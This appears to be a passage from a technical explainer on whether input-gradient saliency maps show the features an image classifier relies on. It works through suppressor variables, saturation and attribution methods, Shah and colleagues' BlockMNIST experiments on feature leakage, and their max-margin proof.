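# Whether input gradients highlight the features a classifier uses

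## Input gradients and the claim made for them

An image classifier is a function that takes an image's pixel values and returns one number for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" and "automobile". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic operations. Training adjusts the weights in these operations until the outputs fit the labels of many example images. The raw number for a class is called its logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one by dividing exp(S_c), where S_c is the logit of class c, by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits.

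The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of one of these scores with respect to every input coordinate, at a particular input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, one per pixel and colour channel, so its input gradient has the same number of entries. Each entry is the rate at which the score would change if the corresponding coordinate rose slightly while the others stayed fixed.

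A small network with two inputs and one hidden unit might compute S = 3 · max(0, 2·x1 − x2 + 1). The function max(0, ·), known as a ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. At the input (1, 1), the expression inside the ReLU equals 2, and the chain rule gives the gradient 3 · (2, −1) = (6, −3). At (−1, 1), the expression equals −2, so the ReLU returns zero and the gradient is (0, 0). The gradient differs between the two inputs even though the weights are the same. Only a linear model is sure to have the same gradient at every input.

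Backpropagation does this chain-rule calculation for networks of any size, working backward from the score through the layers. Training already uses it to compute the derivatives with respect to the weights, and continuing back to the pixels gives the input gradient. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Estimating the gradient by nudging the photograph's coordinates one at a time would take 150,528 extra forward passes.

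### From derivatives to heat maps

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues proposed the gradient as an explanation of a single prediction in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009; published in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2010). Their "explanation vector" is the gradient of a class probability, and they interpreted entries with large absolute values as the features that influence the decision. In their main trial, from drug discovery, they trained a classifier on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures. They then averaged the gradients over 4,512 other compounds. Nine of ten substructures known to be toxic came out near the top of the resulting ranking, and five known to have a detoxifying effect had a mean rank of 138 out of 142. This is decent evidence that gradients can recover real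 chemistry, but it concerns averages over thousands of compounds, and the gradients were checked against chemists' knowledge of molecules, not against what the model computed.

In a smaller trial on handwritten digits in the same paper, the explanation vector for some images of a "2" marked blank areas where added strokes would turn the digit into an "8". The gradient was large there because ink would have pushed the prediction towards "8". This is a reasonable explanation of why the digit was classified as a "2" rather than an "8", but it doesn't show anything present in the image.

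The usual heat map comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They start from a linear model, in which the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and take the size of each weight as the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives at that image, so they use the derivatives in place of the weights. To make the saliency map, they compute the derivatives of the class logit, take absolute values, and keep the largest of the three colour-channel values at each pixel. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so a pixel that would raise the score if it were brighter looks the same as one that would lower it.

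Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels to mark the object's location, and they tested this in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. They used the map to seed a colour-based segmentation and drew a box around the result. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network had learned only from class labels, not object locations. The maps therefore fall on the object often enough to help find it, but the challenge did not measure whether they mark the part of the image that the network responded to.

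### Assumption (A)

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) states the premise behind these maps as assumption (A): "Coordinates with larger input gradient magnitude are more relevant for model prediction." The assumption is about how coordinates rank. If S is the logit of the predicted class and |∂S/∂x_j| exceeds |∂S/∂x_k|, then coordinate j should matter more for this prediction than coordinate k.

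In everyday use, the claim is looser. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe a typical case in which a heat map highlights a cat's ears and the viewer concludes that the ears mattered most to the network's classification of the image as "cat". They object that this conclusion rests on an intuition that nobody has stated in a testable form.

This reading is still taught. Birchfield (2026), in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision*, explains that a pixel with a large gradient is one where a small change would most change the prediction, then glosses it as "a pixel the network is 'looking at'". A few pages later, the book presents saliency maps as answering the question "where is the network looking?" According to the preface, an AI model wrote the book from AI-written online course notes, so the phrase is probably typical of ordinary teaching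 material. However, the chapter also tests its maps on a planted shortcut and recommends some scepticism.

The slide from "a small change here would change the score" to "the network is looking here" runs together three properties of an input coordinate:

- It is discriminative if its value carries information about the label in the data. No model enters into this. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) makes it the formal definition of importance: a statistical dependency between the feature and the target.
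- It is used if changing it, within some stated set of changes, alters the model's output.
- It is locally sensitive if the derivative of the output with respect to it, at the input in question, is not zero.

The gradient measures local sensitivity by definition. The dispute is over whether it also identifies the features relevant to the model's prediction or to the task. Even Shah and colleagues move between these two properties. They formally state (A) in terms of relevance to the model's prediction, but in their abstract they describe gradients as highlighting "discriminative task-relevant features".

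If a derivative is not zero, the model uses that coordinate in the sense that some small change to it alters the output. But a larger derivative does not imply that the model uses the coordinate more. In a linear model, a coordinate with derivative 1 that varies between 0 and 1 in the data can change the score by at most 1, while a coordinate with derivative 0.01 that varies between 0 and 1,000 can change it by up to 10. This is less of a problem for images because pixels share a common scale, but it remains because some pixels hardly vary from one image to the next.

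### A feature the model needs although it carries no information about the label

Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let n be random noise, independent of y. The classifier receives two inputs:

x1 = y + n
x2 = n

The best classifier computes x1 − x2, which equals y exactly. Its gradient is (1, −1) at every input, so a saliency map shows the two coordinates as equally bright, even though x2 is pure noise. If n has a normal distribution with standard deviation 2, guessing the label from the sign of x1 alone is right about 69% of the time, and guessing from x2 alone is right 50% of the time.

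*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013; published in NeuroImage in 2014) opens with this example, using slightly different symbols. In the paper's version, x1 is a brain-imaging channel that records a signal of interest plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and x2 is a channel that records only that disturbance. Statisticians call a variable like x2 a suppressor because it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another variable, without being predictive itself.

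An uninformative input can even appear brighter than an informative one. In a further example, Haufe and colleagues chose two channels with correlated noise and class means that differ only in x1. The correlation with the label is 0.83 for x1 and 0.04 for x2. The optimal linear classifier, which reaches a correlation of 0.92, gives x2 twice as much weight as x1, so a ranking by gradient size would put the uninformative channel first. For linear models, Haufe and colleagues propose converting the weights into an "activation pattern", which is essentially the covariance of each input with the model's output. In the earlier small example, that gives 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. The calculation needs the data as well as the model, and it shows where the signal appears rather than what the model computes with.

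The gradient describes the effect of x2 on the function x1 − x2 exactly. If x2 changes and x1 doesn't, the output changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Setting x2 to zero leaves the classifier with only x1, and accuracy drops to 69%. In this example, (A) therefore holds if it is about features "used by the model", but fails if it is about features "discriminative in the data".

One could argue that x2 is important because, although it carries no information about the label alone, it does once x1 is known. When x1 = 2.5, for example, the label is +1 if x2 = 1.5 and −1 if x2 = 3.5. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) acknowledges this conditional dependence but still defines importance by the association of the single feature with the target. That is one possible definition, and it is more useful for learning where the signal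 is in the world than for debugging the model.

The meaning of "used" is also unsettled. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) consider what happens when the noise varies. x1 and x2 then move together, their difference stays the same, and the output does not change. They conclude that such cases call into question the notion of a model "using a feature". A more modest conclusion seems enough: the model uses x2 with respect to edits of x2 alone, but not with respect to changes in the source of the noise. Anyone who claims that a model uses a feature has to say which changes they mean.

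Suppressors also occur outside brain scans. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model corrects for age, and an attribution method marks age as important. They suggest that lighting and weather could be suppressors in photographs. A reader who sees weight on a protected attribute, for example, might conclude that the model predicts from it, when the model may only be removing that attribute's influence from other inputs.

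### Features that determine the output and have zero gradient

The opposite failure needs only a flat stretch in the function. Let

f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2)

and take the input (1, 1). The sum is 2, well past the point where f levels off at 1, so small changes to either input have no effect and the gradient is (0, 0). Setting both inputs to zero takes the output from 1 to 0. Everything the function returned came from two coordinates that a saliency map would leave dark. This is saturation, and Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small network of this kind to motivate their own attribution method, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input.

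They point out that removing the inputs one at a time also fails here. With x1 at zero, x2 alone keeps the output at 1, and vice versa. So neither input counts as used under small changes or single removals, but both do when they are removed together.

The first paper on the subject, by Baehrens and colleagues, noted that the gradient can be zero even for a feature that decides the class. In their example, three clusters of points lie in a horizontal row, and the middle cluster belongs to a different class from the outer two. Horizontal position decides the class, but at the centre of the middle cluster the class probability peaks, so its gradient is zero. They suggest using second derivatives at such points, which recover the relevant direction but not its sign, and they concede that this does not work where the probability is flat.

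Saturation is also one reason to differentiate logits instead of probabilities. The gradient of the softmax probability P_c is

∂P_c/∂x = P_c · (∂S_c/∂x − Σ_k P_k · ∂S_k/∂x)

where the sum runs over all classes. As P_c approaches 1, the sum approaches ∂S_c/∂x and the bracket shrinks to zero (so long as the logit gradients stay bounded), so the more confident the prediction, the fainter the gradient. Logits avoid this last flattening. They do not avoid flat regions that arise earlier in the network, as in f above.

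### Other attribution methods, and adversarial training

Several methods are meant to improve the plain input gradient or replace it. SmoothGrad adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the value of its input coordinate. Occlusion, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to image networks, covers part of the input and records how much the output changes. Grad-CAM weights each feature map in a late layer by its average gradient and adds the weighted maps into a coarse heat map.

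Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deals with saturation by looking at more than one point. It needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for "absent", for which the authors suggest a black image in object recognition. It then collects gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

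The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). For f(x) = min(1, x1 + x2), with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the gradient is (1, 1) along the first half of the line from baseline to input and (0, 0) along the second half, so x1 and x2 each receive an attribution of 1/2.

The table applies five of the methods to both examples. In the suppressor example, y = 1 and n = 2, so the input is (3, 2). The baseline and the replacement value in occlusion are both zero.

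| Method | min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1) | x1 − x2 at (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| SmoothGrad, noise of standard deviation 0.2 | about (0.0002, 0.0002) | (1, −1) |
| Gradient × input | (0, 0) | (3, −2) |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | (0, 0) | (3, −2) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1/2, 1/2) | (3, −2) |

Only Integrated Gradients attributes much importance to the saturated inputs, and all five methods attribute importance to the suppressor. The two problems are independent, so fixing saturation does not fix the suppressor problem.

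The factor x_i − x′_i also has a drawback, because it gives zero attribution to any coordinate equal to its baseline value, whatever the model does with that coordinate. With a black baseline, black pixels get zero attribution even when the object is a black cat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, lists zeros, the average input, random training examples and blurred copies of the image as common baselines, and concludes that "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". The plain gradient needs no baseline, which Shrikumar and colleagues consider a limitation because the gradient then describes only how the function behaves at a single point.

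Another approach is to change the network rather than the attribution method. In adversarial training, each step searches for the change to the input, within a small limit ε, that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed input. A model trained this way is called robust, and one trained on unaltered data is called standard. Adversarial training penalises strong responses to small input changes, so it acts on the same quantity that a saliency map displays. Among other tests, Shah and colleagues compared the gradients of both kinds of model on BlockMNIST, a set of images in which they had chosen in advance which half would carry the label.

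## An experiment with a known signal, BlockMNIST

Nobody knows for certain which pixels in an ordinary photograph a network's prediction depends on. If a saliency map highlights the background, the map may be misleading, or the network may really depend on the background. Shah and colleagues (NeurIPS 2021) built BlockMNIST to avoid this ambiguity.

### The images

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, each a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. A BlockMNIST image stacks two blocks of this size vertically. The signal block is an MNIST image of a 0 or a 1, and this digit is the label. The null block contains the same square figure of horizontal, vertical and slanted lines for both labels. Each block is equally likely to be on top.

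The design copies two properties of photographs: the position of the object varies, and objects and backgrounds share simple patterns, such as edges, that do not reveal the class on their own. The lines in the null block supply the background edges. If the null block were blank, a map that only traced edges would pass the test.

Since only the digit determines the label, Shah and colleagues can restate assumption (A) for this dataset as the claim that gradients highlight the signal block over the null block. This restatement also requires that the trained networks depend on the signal block and not on the null block, because (A) is about relevance to the model's prediction.

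### The networks and the blanking check

Shah and colleagues trained standard and robust versions of two kinds of network. One was a two-layer MLP (multilayer perceptron), in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The other was ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. They used adversarial training for the robust versions, with changes to each image limited to a Euclidean length of 2 for ResNet18 and 4 for the MLP. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 2 can turn four black pixels white or shift all 1,568 pixels by about 0.05 each.

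Both standard and robust networks reached 99.99% accuracy on test images. Shah and colleagues infer from this that the predictions depend solely on the signal block, but accuracy alone doesn't quite establish that. The null block carries no information about the label, but its position shows where the digit is, and a network could in principle use it to select the half of the image with the digit. As the suppressor example showed, a good classifier can depend on an input that is uninformative by itself.

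Their second check is therefore more important. They set every pixel in the null block to zero and found that predictions stayed the same on almost every image, though they give no exact figure. So the networks do not need the pattern to classify the digit.

This check also has limits. It compares predicted classes, not logits, and when one logit is much larger than the other, both can change substantially without changing the class. It also tests only one kind of edit. The null block is not a used feature with respect to blanking, as far as the predicted class is concerned, but the check does not test what would happen if someone drew a digit over the pattern. A later dispute over what the maps mean centres on that untested case.

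### What the gradients mark

Shah and colleagues made a saliency map for each image from the logit of the predicted class. With the standard MLP and the standard ResNet18, the maps highlight both the digit and the null block. With the robust versions, the digit stands out clearly and the null block is almost dark. The four images in the main paper and the forty in the appendix all show this contrast.

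The blanking check shows that a standard network would almost always have given the same answer without the square pattern. But someone who read the network's map in the usual way would conclude that the pattern helped to classify the image as, say, a "1".

Shah and colleagues also ranked the pixels of each test image by gradient size and computed the share of the top-ranked pixels that fell in the null block. They used cut-offs from 2.5% of the image (39 pixels) to 30% (470 pixels) and averaged the results over the test set. For both architectures, the average share was much larger for the standard network than for the robust one.

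A ranking that ignored the image would put half of the top pixels in the null block. The results appear only as bar charts, whose scales end at 0.4 for ResNet18 and 0.5 for the MLP. This suggests that the standard networks' gradients either favour the signal block somewhat or treat the two blocks about equally. The gradients separate the blocks poorly, but they do not seem to rank uninformative pixels above informative ones, as they sometimes do in the same authors' retraining tests on ordinary images.

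Shah and colleagues call this count a proxy for leakage. This measure uses only the positions of the top-ranked pixels, so a pixel that barely makes the cutoff counts as much as the brightest one. It also doesn't reflect the shape of the marks in the null block.

### The feature leakage hypothesis

The gradients may highlight the null block because its lines create many edges, and convolutional networks contain many filters that respond to edges. Shah and colleagues propose another explanation, which they call feature leakage. When the position of the informative part varies between images, a standard model's gradients highlight its position in the current image and also its positions in other images. If the digit is at the bottom of an image, the top half of the gradient map would then be bright too, because other images have their digit there.

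A case with only two coordinates shows how this can happen. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the input be either (y, 0) or (0, y), so that the signal is in one position and the other is empty. The function

S = x1 + x2

equals y on every input. Its gradient is (1, 1) everywhere, so a map marks the empty position as brightly as the one that holds the signal. Setting the empty position to zero changes nothing, since it is zero already.

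Other functions solve the same task without leakage. Let

h(t) = 2·max(0, t − ½) − 2·max(0, −t − ½)

which equals 1 at t = 1, −1 at t = −1 and 0 at t = 0, and is flat between −½ and ½. Then h(x1) + h(x2) also equals y on every input, but its gradient at (1, 0) is (2, 0), which marks only the signal. Both functions are perfectly accurate, so accuracy cannot reveal which kind of function a network has learned. Leakage depends on which of the many accurate functions training happens to produce, and Shah and colleagues prove for a simplified version of BlockMNIST that standard training can favour the leaking kind.

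### BlockMNIST-Top

To test the hypothesis on real networks, Shah and colleagues made a second dataset, BlockMNIST-Top. It has the same digits and null pattern, but the digit is always in the top half and the pattern in the bottom half. The pattern should still be bright if edges caused the bright null blocks, but dark if leakage caused them, because no image in this dataset has a digit in the bottom half.

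The gradients of the standard MLP and the standard ResNet18 now mark the digit and suppress the pattern, even without adversarial training. For both architectures, the share of top-ranked pixels in the null block is also much smaller than for standard networks trained on BlockMNIST.

This is good evidence against the edge explanation, since the edges are the same in both datasets. It is weaker evidence for leakage, because fixing the positions both keeps digits out of the lower half and makes the lower half identical in every image. Training is unlikely to make a network sensitive to pixels that never change. The control therefore doesn't show whether gradients spread to places where other images carry their *signal*, as the hypothesis requires, or to any place where images differ. Filling the lower half with patterns that vary but are uninformative would separate these possibilities. The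 proof for the simplified dataset partly fills this gap, because some of the dataset's blocks contain weak random noise unrelated to the label, and the gradient on those blocks is zero.

### Moving the digit to an untrained position

The result for ResNet18 may seem odd because a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so one might expect it to recognise a digit wherever it appears. If it did, training on BlockMNIST-Top would also make it sensitive to digits in the lower half, and fixing the digit's position should have made little difference to the map.

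Shah and colleagues checked this by moving the digit. Networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top get 100% of such images right, but their accuracy falls to about 55% when the digit is in the bottom block. Always answering "1" would be right almost as often, about 54% of the time, if the test images keep the proportions of MNIST's test set, which has 1,135 ones and 980 zeros.

Their explanation is that convolutional networks ignore position only when the object is far enough from the edge of the image. The units in the final layers of a ResNet respond to a large area, and in these images the digit is always close to the top or bottom edge. They cite earlier research showing that convolutional networks can use boundary effects to learn filters that respond only at particular locations in the image.

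The drop in accuracy also helps to interpret the gradient maps. For a network trained on BlockMNIST-Top, the lower half of the map is dark, and the network cannot classify a digit placed there. For a standard network trained on BlockMNIST, the lower half is bright even when it contains only the pattern, and the network classifies digits there almost perfectly. In both cases, the gradient matches the places where the network can use a digit better than it matches the digit's actual location. However, this comparison is indirect, because moving the digit down also moves the pattern up, where it never appeared in training.

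### Other digits, and random initial weights

The digits 0 and 1 are among the easiest to tell apart, so the result might depend on that choice. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2 against 4, with 3 against 7, and with all ten digits as ten classes. For 3 against 7, the robust networks had a different kind of limit, which allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.15. In all three variants, they again report that standard gradients mark both blocks, that robust gradients mark the digit, and that standard gradients mark the digit rather than both blocks when the digit is always on top. Their evidence is rows of example images, forty for each BlockMNIST variant and twenty for each version with the digit on top. The variants show that the effect is not peculiar to one pair of digits, but because the pixel count was not repeated, they don't show whether the effect grows or shrinks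 as the task gets harder.

They also tested whether noise in the maps could be left over from before training, when a network's weights, and therefore its gradients, are random. They compared the gradient at every pixel before and after standard training on four ordinary image datasets: SVHN (house numbers), Fashion MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 (both photographs of objects and animals). The correlations were between −0.002 and 0.009, which is effectively zero. They also report that the gradients were at least ten times larger after training than before. The axis labels on their plots imply the opposite, apparently because they are swapped, but this does not affect the correlations.

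They conclude that training causes the poor quality of the gradients, not lingering effects of the random initial weights. This comparison does not include BlockMNIST, but the control with the digit on top supports the same conclusion. Those networks also start from random weights, yet the null block in their maps is dark.

### Other attribution methods leak too

Shah and colleagues then applied five other attribution methods to the same networks. Three were introduced earlier: Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad (with noise of standard deviation 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5) and occlusion (with patches of size 5 and 10). The fourth, Guided Backprop, runs the usual backward pass but sets negative values to zero at every layer. The fifth, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), divides the output score among the units of each earlier layer in turn, down to the pixels.

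On standard networks trained on BlockMNIST, all five methods mark the null block as well as the digit. With one exception, all five mark only the digit when the network is robust or when the digit is always at the top. Leakage therefore also affects methods other than the plain gradient, and averaging over noisy copies of the image or adding up gradients along a path does not remove it. These comparisons are only visual, so they cannot be used to rank the methods by how much they leak.

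The occlusion result is the most informative because occlusion doesn't use derivatives. If it marks the null block, covering part of the pattern must change the output at least slightly. This can be true even though removing the whole pattern in the blanking check left nearly all predictions unchanged. The blanking check looked only at the predicted class, while an occlusion map shows changes in the score, which may be far too small to change the class. Covering part of the pattern also leaves a broken figure that never occurred in training, and the network may respond to it differently than to an empty block. The pictures do not show how large the changes are relative to the score. Still, they make it hard to dismiss leakage as a side effect of taking derivatives.

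The exception is LRP on ResNet18. On some BlockMNIST images, it marks only the null block. It also marks the pattern when the digit is always on top, and it still leaks on the robust ResNet18. The main text of the appendix states that no method leaks in these last two settings, but the figure captions list LRP as an exception. On the MLP, LRP behaves like the other methods. Shah and colleagues call the results surprising and do not explain them. Since this behavior appears with only one architecture, and in settings where no other method leaks, it probably has more to do with how LRP passes relevance through a ResNet than with feature leakage.

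### Later measurements

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, reproduced the effect and measured it. They used Integrated Gradients because saturation can make the plain gradient unreliable. To compute their leakage score, they took the L2 norm of the null block's pixel attributions in each image, with a black block as the baseline, and averaged it over images. The score would be 0 if the null block had no importance to the network's output.

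| Training | Leakage score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.657 | 99.12% |
| Adversarial, one-step search (FGSM) | 3.324 | 99.02% |
| Adversarial, repeated search (PGD) | 2.313 | 98.97% |

The difference between standard and robust networks is in the same direction as in the original pictures, but smaller. Adversarial training with a repeated search for the worst change, the kind Shah and colleagues used for their robust networks, lowers the score by 37%, and the faster one-step version lowers it by only 9%. In the original pictures, the null block looks almost completely dark for a robust network. The results are not directly comparable, because the attribution method is different and the task seems harder, judging by the accuracies, probably because it uses all ten digits.

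The score also has two weaknesses. It measures attributions in the null block without dividing by those in the signal block, so a network with smaller attributions everywhere would appear to leak less even if its maps looked exactly the same. A high score also does not mean that the pattern as a whole affects the output. Integrated Gradients values add up to the total change in the output, so when the digit stays in place and only the null block goes from black to its normal pattern, positive and negative values can cancel, leaving a high score but no net effect on the output.

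The most recent use of BlockMNIST is in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), by Yang, Akhtar and colleagues. They treat leakage as a fault in the network itself, which they define as a classifier relying on "uninformative artifacts". They try to repair it by editing the weights of selected layers, using one image and a cleaned version of it. The leakage score falls from 3.597 to 2.417, while accuracy hardly changes, from 99.17% to 99.03%.

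Shah and colleagues had used the term for a property of a network's gradients, where the network, according to their blanking check, does not need the null block. The drop in the 2026 experiment shows that editing the weights can reduce the attributions in the null block. It does not show that the original network relied on the pattern for its predictions, because the experiment measured success with an attribution.

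## A proof that training can spread gradients beyond the signal

The BlockMNIST experiments show that standard training produces networks whose gradients leak, but they don't show why. To study the cause, Shah and colleagues use a simplified dataset. For this dataset, they can write down a classifier that training should approach and compute its input gradients by hand.

### The simplified dataset

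Each input consists of d blocks of numbers, with d even. To make an example, draw the label y as +1 or −1 with equal probability, pick a block j at random from the first d/2, and let

x = (η·g_1, …, y·u* + η·g_j, …, η·g_d)

Here u* is a fixed pattern of length 1, each g_i is a random vector of length at most 1, and η sets the strength of the noise. The pattern u* stands in for the digit. It appears in one block per example, and its sign is the label.

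The first d/2 blocks are task-relevant, because each holds the pattern in some examples. The other d/2 blocks only ever contain noise. They are like the lower half of BlockMNIST-Top, where no digit ever appears, except that their contents vary between examples. Shah and colleagues liken them to the null block of BlockMNIST, but that comparison is looser. Either half of a BlockMNIST image can hold the digit, so a null block is more like a task-relevant block without the pattern.

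### What the theorem states

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. A unit with input weights r, bias b and output weight w computes w · max(0, r·x + b). The logit f(x) is the average of all the units' outputs. The analysis takes the limit of infinitely many units, where the list of units becomes a probability distribution over possible units.

The margin on an example is y·f(x), which is positive when the classification is correct. A max-margin classifier makes the smallest margin in the dataset as large as possible while every unit satisfies w² + ‖r‖² + b² = 1. Without this limit, scaling up the weights could raise the margin. Chizat and Bach showed in 2020 that if gradient descent on such an infinitely wide network converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier.

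Shah and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that if η is below 1/(10d), there is a max-margin classifier whose input gradient, on every example, has the same non-zero length on each of the d/2 task-relevant blocks and is zero on every noise block. The theorem is about the gradient of the loss, which is the gradient of the logit times a non-zero number, so both gradients rank the blocks identically.

With ten blocks, a saliency map would show five equally bright blocks, and a reader could not tell from it which one holds the signal. The noise blocks would be dark, so in this model gradients spread to the places where other examples carry their signal, but not to every place where examples differ. BlockMNIST-Top left this question open.

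### How the proof works

The classifier in the proof has two kinds of hidden unit in equal proportion. Let z be the vector with a copy of u* in every task-relevant block and zeros in the noise blocks. The first kind of unit has a positive output weight and input weights proportional to z. The second kind has the opposite signs for both, and all units have the same positive bias. The output therefore depends on the input only through z·x, which adds up how strongly u* appears in all the task-relevant blocks. By the chain rule, the gradient is a multiple of z at every input. This gives the pattern in the theorem and means that the gradient has the shape of u* even on an empty block.

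The harder part is showing that no other units achieve a larger margin. The proof treats the problem as a game in which one player picks hidden units to raise the margin and the other picks examples to lower it. It is enough to find a mix of examples against which the two proposed units are the best choice, and to check that no other examples give the classifier a smaller margin. In the mix that works, the noise in every task-relevant block of each example opposes the signal as strongly as it can.

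Against this mix, Shah and colleagues take an arbitrary unit and improve it in steps:

1. Delete any input weights on the noise blocks, and any part of the other weights that does not point along u*. These weights use up part of the norm without affecting the output on these examples.
2. If the unit weights u* positively in some blocks and negatively in others, make the signs agree. This raises the average margin.
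3. Replace the largest and smallest of the remaining weights by their mean, and repeat until all are equal. The average margin does not fall, and the norm shrinks, so there is norm to spare for raising the margin.

These steps apply to units with a bias of zero or more. A separate calculation shows that units with a negative bias do worse.

The leakage comes from the third step. The weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) have the same sum, but the first vector has length 1 and the second has length 0.71. When a signal may appear in any of several places, covering them all with one unit takes less total vector length than using a separate unit for each.

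### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 1 proves that a max-margin classifier with these gradients exists, but not that every trained network is one. The averaging step suggests that there is no other max-margin classifier, since a unit with unequal weights always uses more norm than it needs, but the paper does not claim this. A larger limitation is that real networks may not be max-margin classifiers. The result of Chizat and Bach assumes infinite width and convergence, and it does not show how close a finite network is to the limit when training stops.

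The noise condition is also strict. With ten blocks, η must be below 0.01, so the noise in any block is at most 1% as long as the signal. Summing five blocks therefore adds almost no noise. With stronger noise, a classifier that used the empty blocks would perform worse, and the theorem does not cover that case.

Shah and colleagues also trained a finite ReLU network with 10,000 hidden units on a version with ten blocks, each a single number, and no noise. Its gradients put equal weight on all five task-relevant coordinates, as the theorem predicts. So did the gradients of a linear model, which are the same for every input. The ReLU network could have learned gradients that mark only the signal, but standard training did not produce them.

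### Two classifiers with the same outputs and different gradients

In this version, u* = 1, and the data points are e_1 to e_5 with label +1 and −e_1 to −e_5 with label −1, where e_j has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Coordinates 6 to 10 are always zero. Write relu(t) for max(0, t), and compare

f1(x) = 2·(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5)

f2(x) = Σ [relu(3·x_i − 1) − relu(−3·x_i − 1)], summed over i = 1, …, 5

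Both return 2 on every positive data point and −2 on every negative one. For f2 at e_3, the third term is relu(2) − relu(−4) = 2, and each of the other four is relu(−1) − relu(−1) = 0.

At e_3, the gradient of f1 is 2 on each of the first five coordinates. The gradient of f2 is 3 on the third coordinate and zero everywhere else, because each term of f2 is flat while its coordinate lies between −1/3 and 1/3. So a saliency map of f1 has five bright spots, while a map of f2 has one.

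The theorem's classifier is close to f1. Scaled up to return ±2 on the data, it is relu(s + 1) − relu(1 − s), where s = x1 + … + x5. This equals f1 when s is between −1 and 1, and its slope is half as large outside that range. The data points lie exactly where the slope changes, so the gradient there has the same value in all five coordinates, either 2 or 1 depending on the side.

The table shows what each classifier returns when the input is e_3 and only x1 changes.

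| Value of x1 | f1 | f2 | Theorem's classifier, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the original input) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 2 | 2.3 |
| −0.3 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding 0.3 to x1 moves f1 to 2.6 and leaves f2 at 2, as the gradients indicate. But setting x1 to −1, which adds a full negative signal in the first position, takes both functions to 0. The prediction of f2 therefore depends on coordinate 1 even though its gradient there is zero, so a zero gradient does not show that a classifier ignores a coordinate.

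Blanking would not reveal this either, since x1 is already zero. At e_3, f2 does not use coordinate 1 for changes smaller than 1/3, but for changes of size 1 it uses the coordinate exactly as much as f1 does.

The max-margin criterion explains why standard training should produce something like f1 rather than f2. With every unit scaled to norm 1, the theorem's classifier has a margin of 1/(2√6), or about 0.204, on each data point. Scaled the same way, f2 has a margin of about 0.032, less than a sixth as much. Its margin is smaller because each of its units responds to only one of the ten data points, compared with five for each unit in the theorem's classifier, and because its negative biases subtract from the output even when the signal is present.

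### The conjecture about robust training

Adversarial training changes this comparison. Suppose an attacker can alter every coordinate of e_3 by up to ε. Lowering the first five coordinates by ε each takes f1 to 2·(1 − 5ε), which is negative once ε exceeds 0.2. With ε = 0.35, f1 falls to −1.5, while f2 can fall no lower than 0.75. Small responses to the empty positions add up, so a classifier that must withstand changes in all positions at once has to avoid them. In Shah and colleagues' experiment on this dataset, a network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.35 per coordinate had gradients that clearly marked the signal coordinate over the others.

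The function f2 is the classifier in the paper's Conjecture 1, apart from a scale factor of about 63. The conjecture is that, for the version with single-number blocks and no noise, this classifier is a max-margin classifier for adversarial training when each coordinate may change by an amount "close to 0.5". Lemma 1 is that the classifier's loss gradient, on every data point, is non-zero only at the coordinate with the signal. Its short proof is essentially the calculation for e_3 above. If the conjecture were also true, robust training on this dataset would remove leakage.

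Shah and colleagues could not prove the conjecture because they could not work out the max-margin classifier for adversarial training, even in this simple case. The premise that adversarial training converges to such a classifier is also not fully established. They attribute it to a personal communication from Chizat, and it assumes that the search inside each training step always finds the worst possible change. As evidence for the conjecture, they trained a network with 50,000 hidden units and found that, as it implies, the units aligned with a single coordinate had large output weights and most biases were negative.

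As worded, the conjecture fails for ten coordinates. When ε is between 1/3 and 2/3, the worst-case output of f2 at e_3 is 6 − 15ε, which is negative for any budget above 0.4. The function

f3(x) = Σ [relu(2·x_i − 1) − relu(−2·x_i − 1)], summed over i = 1, …, 5

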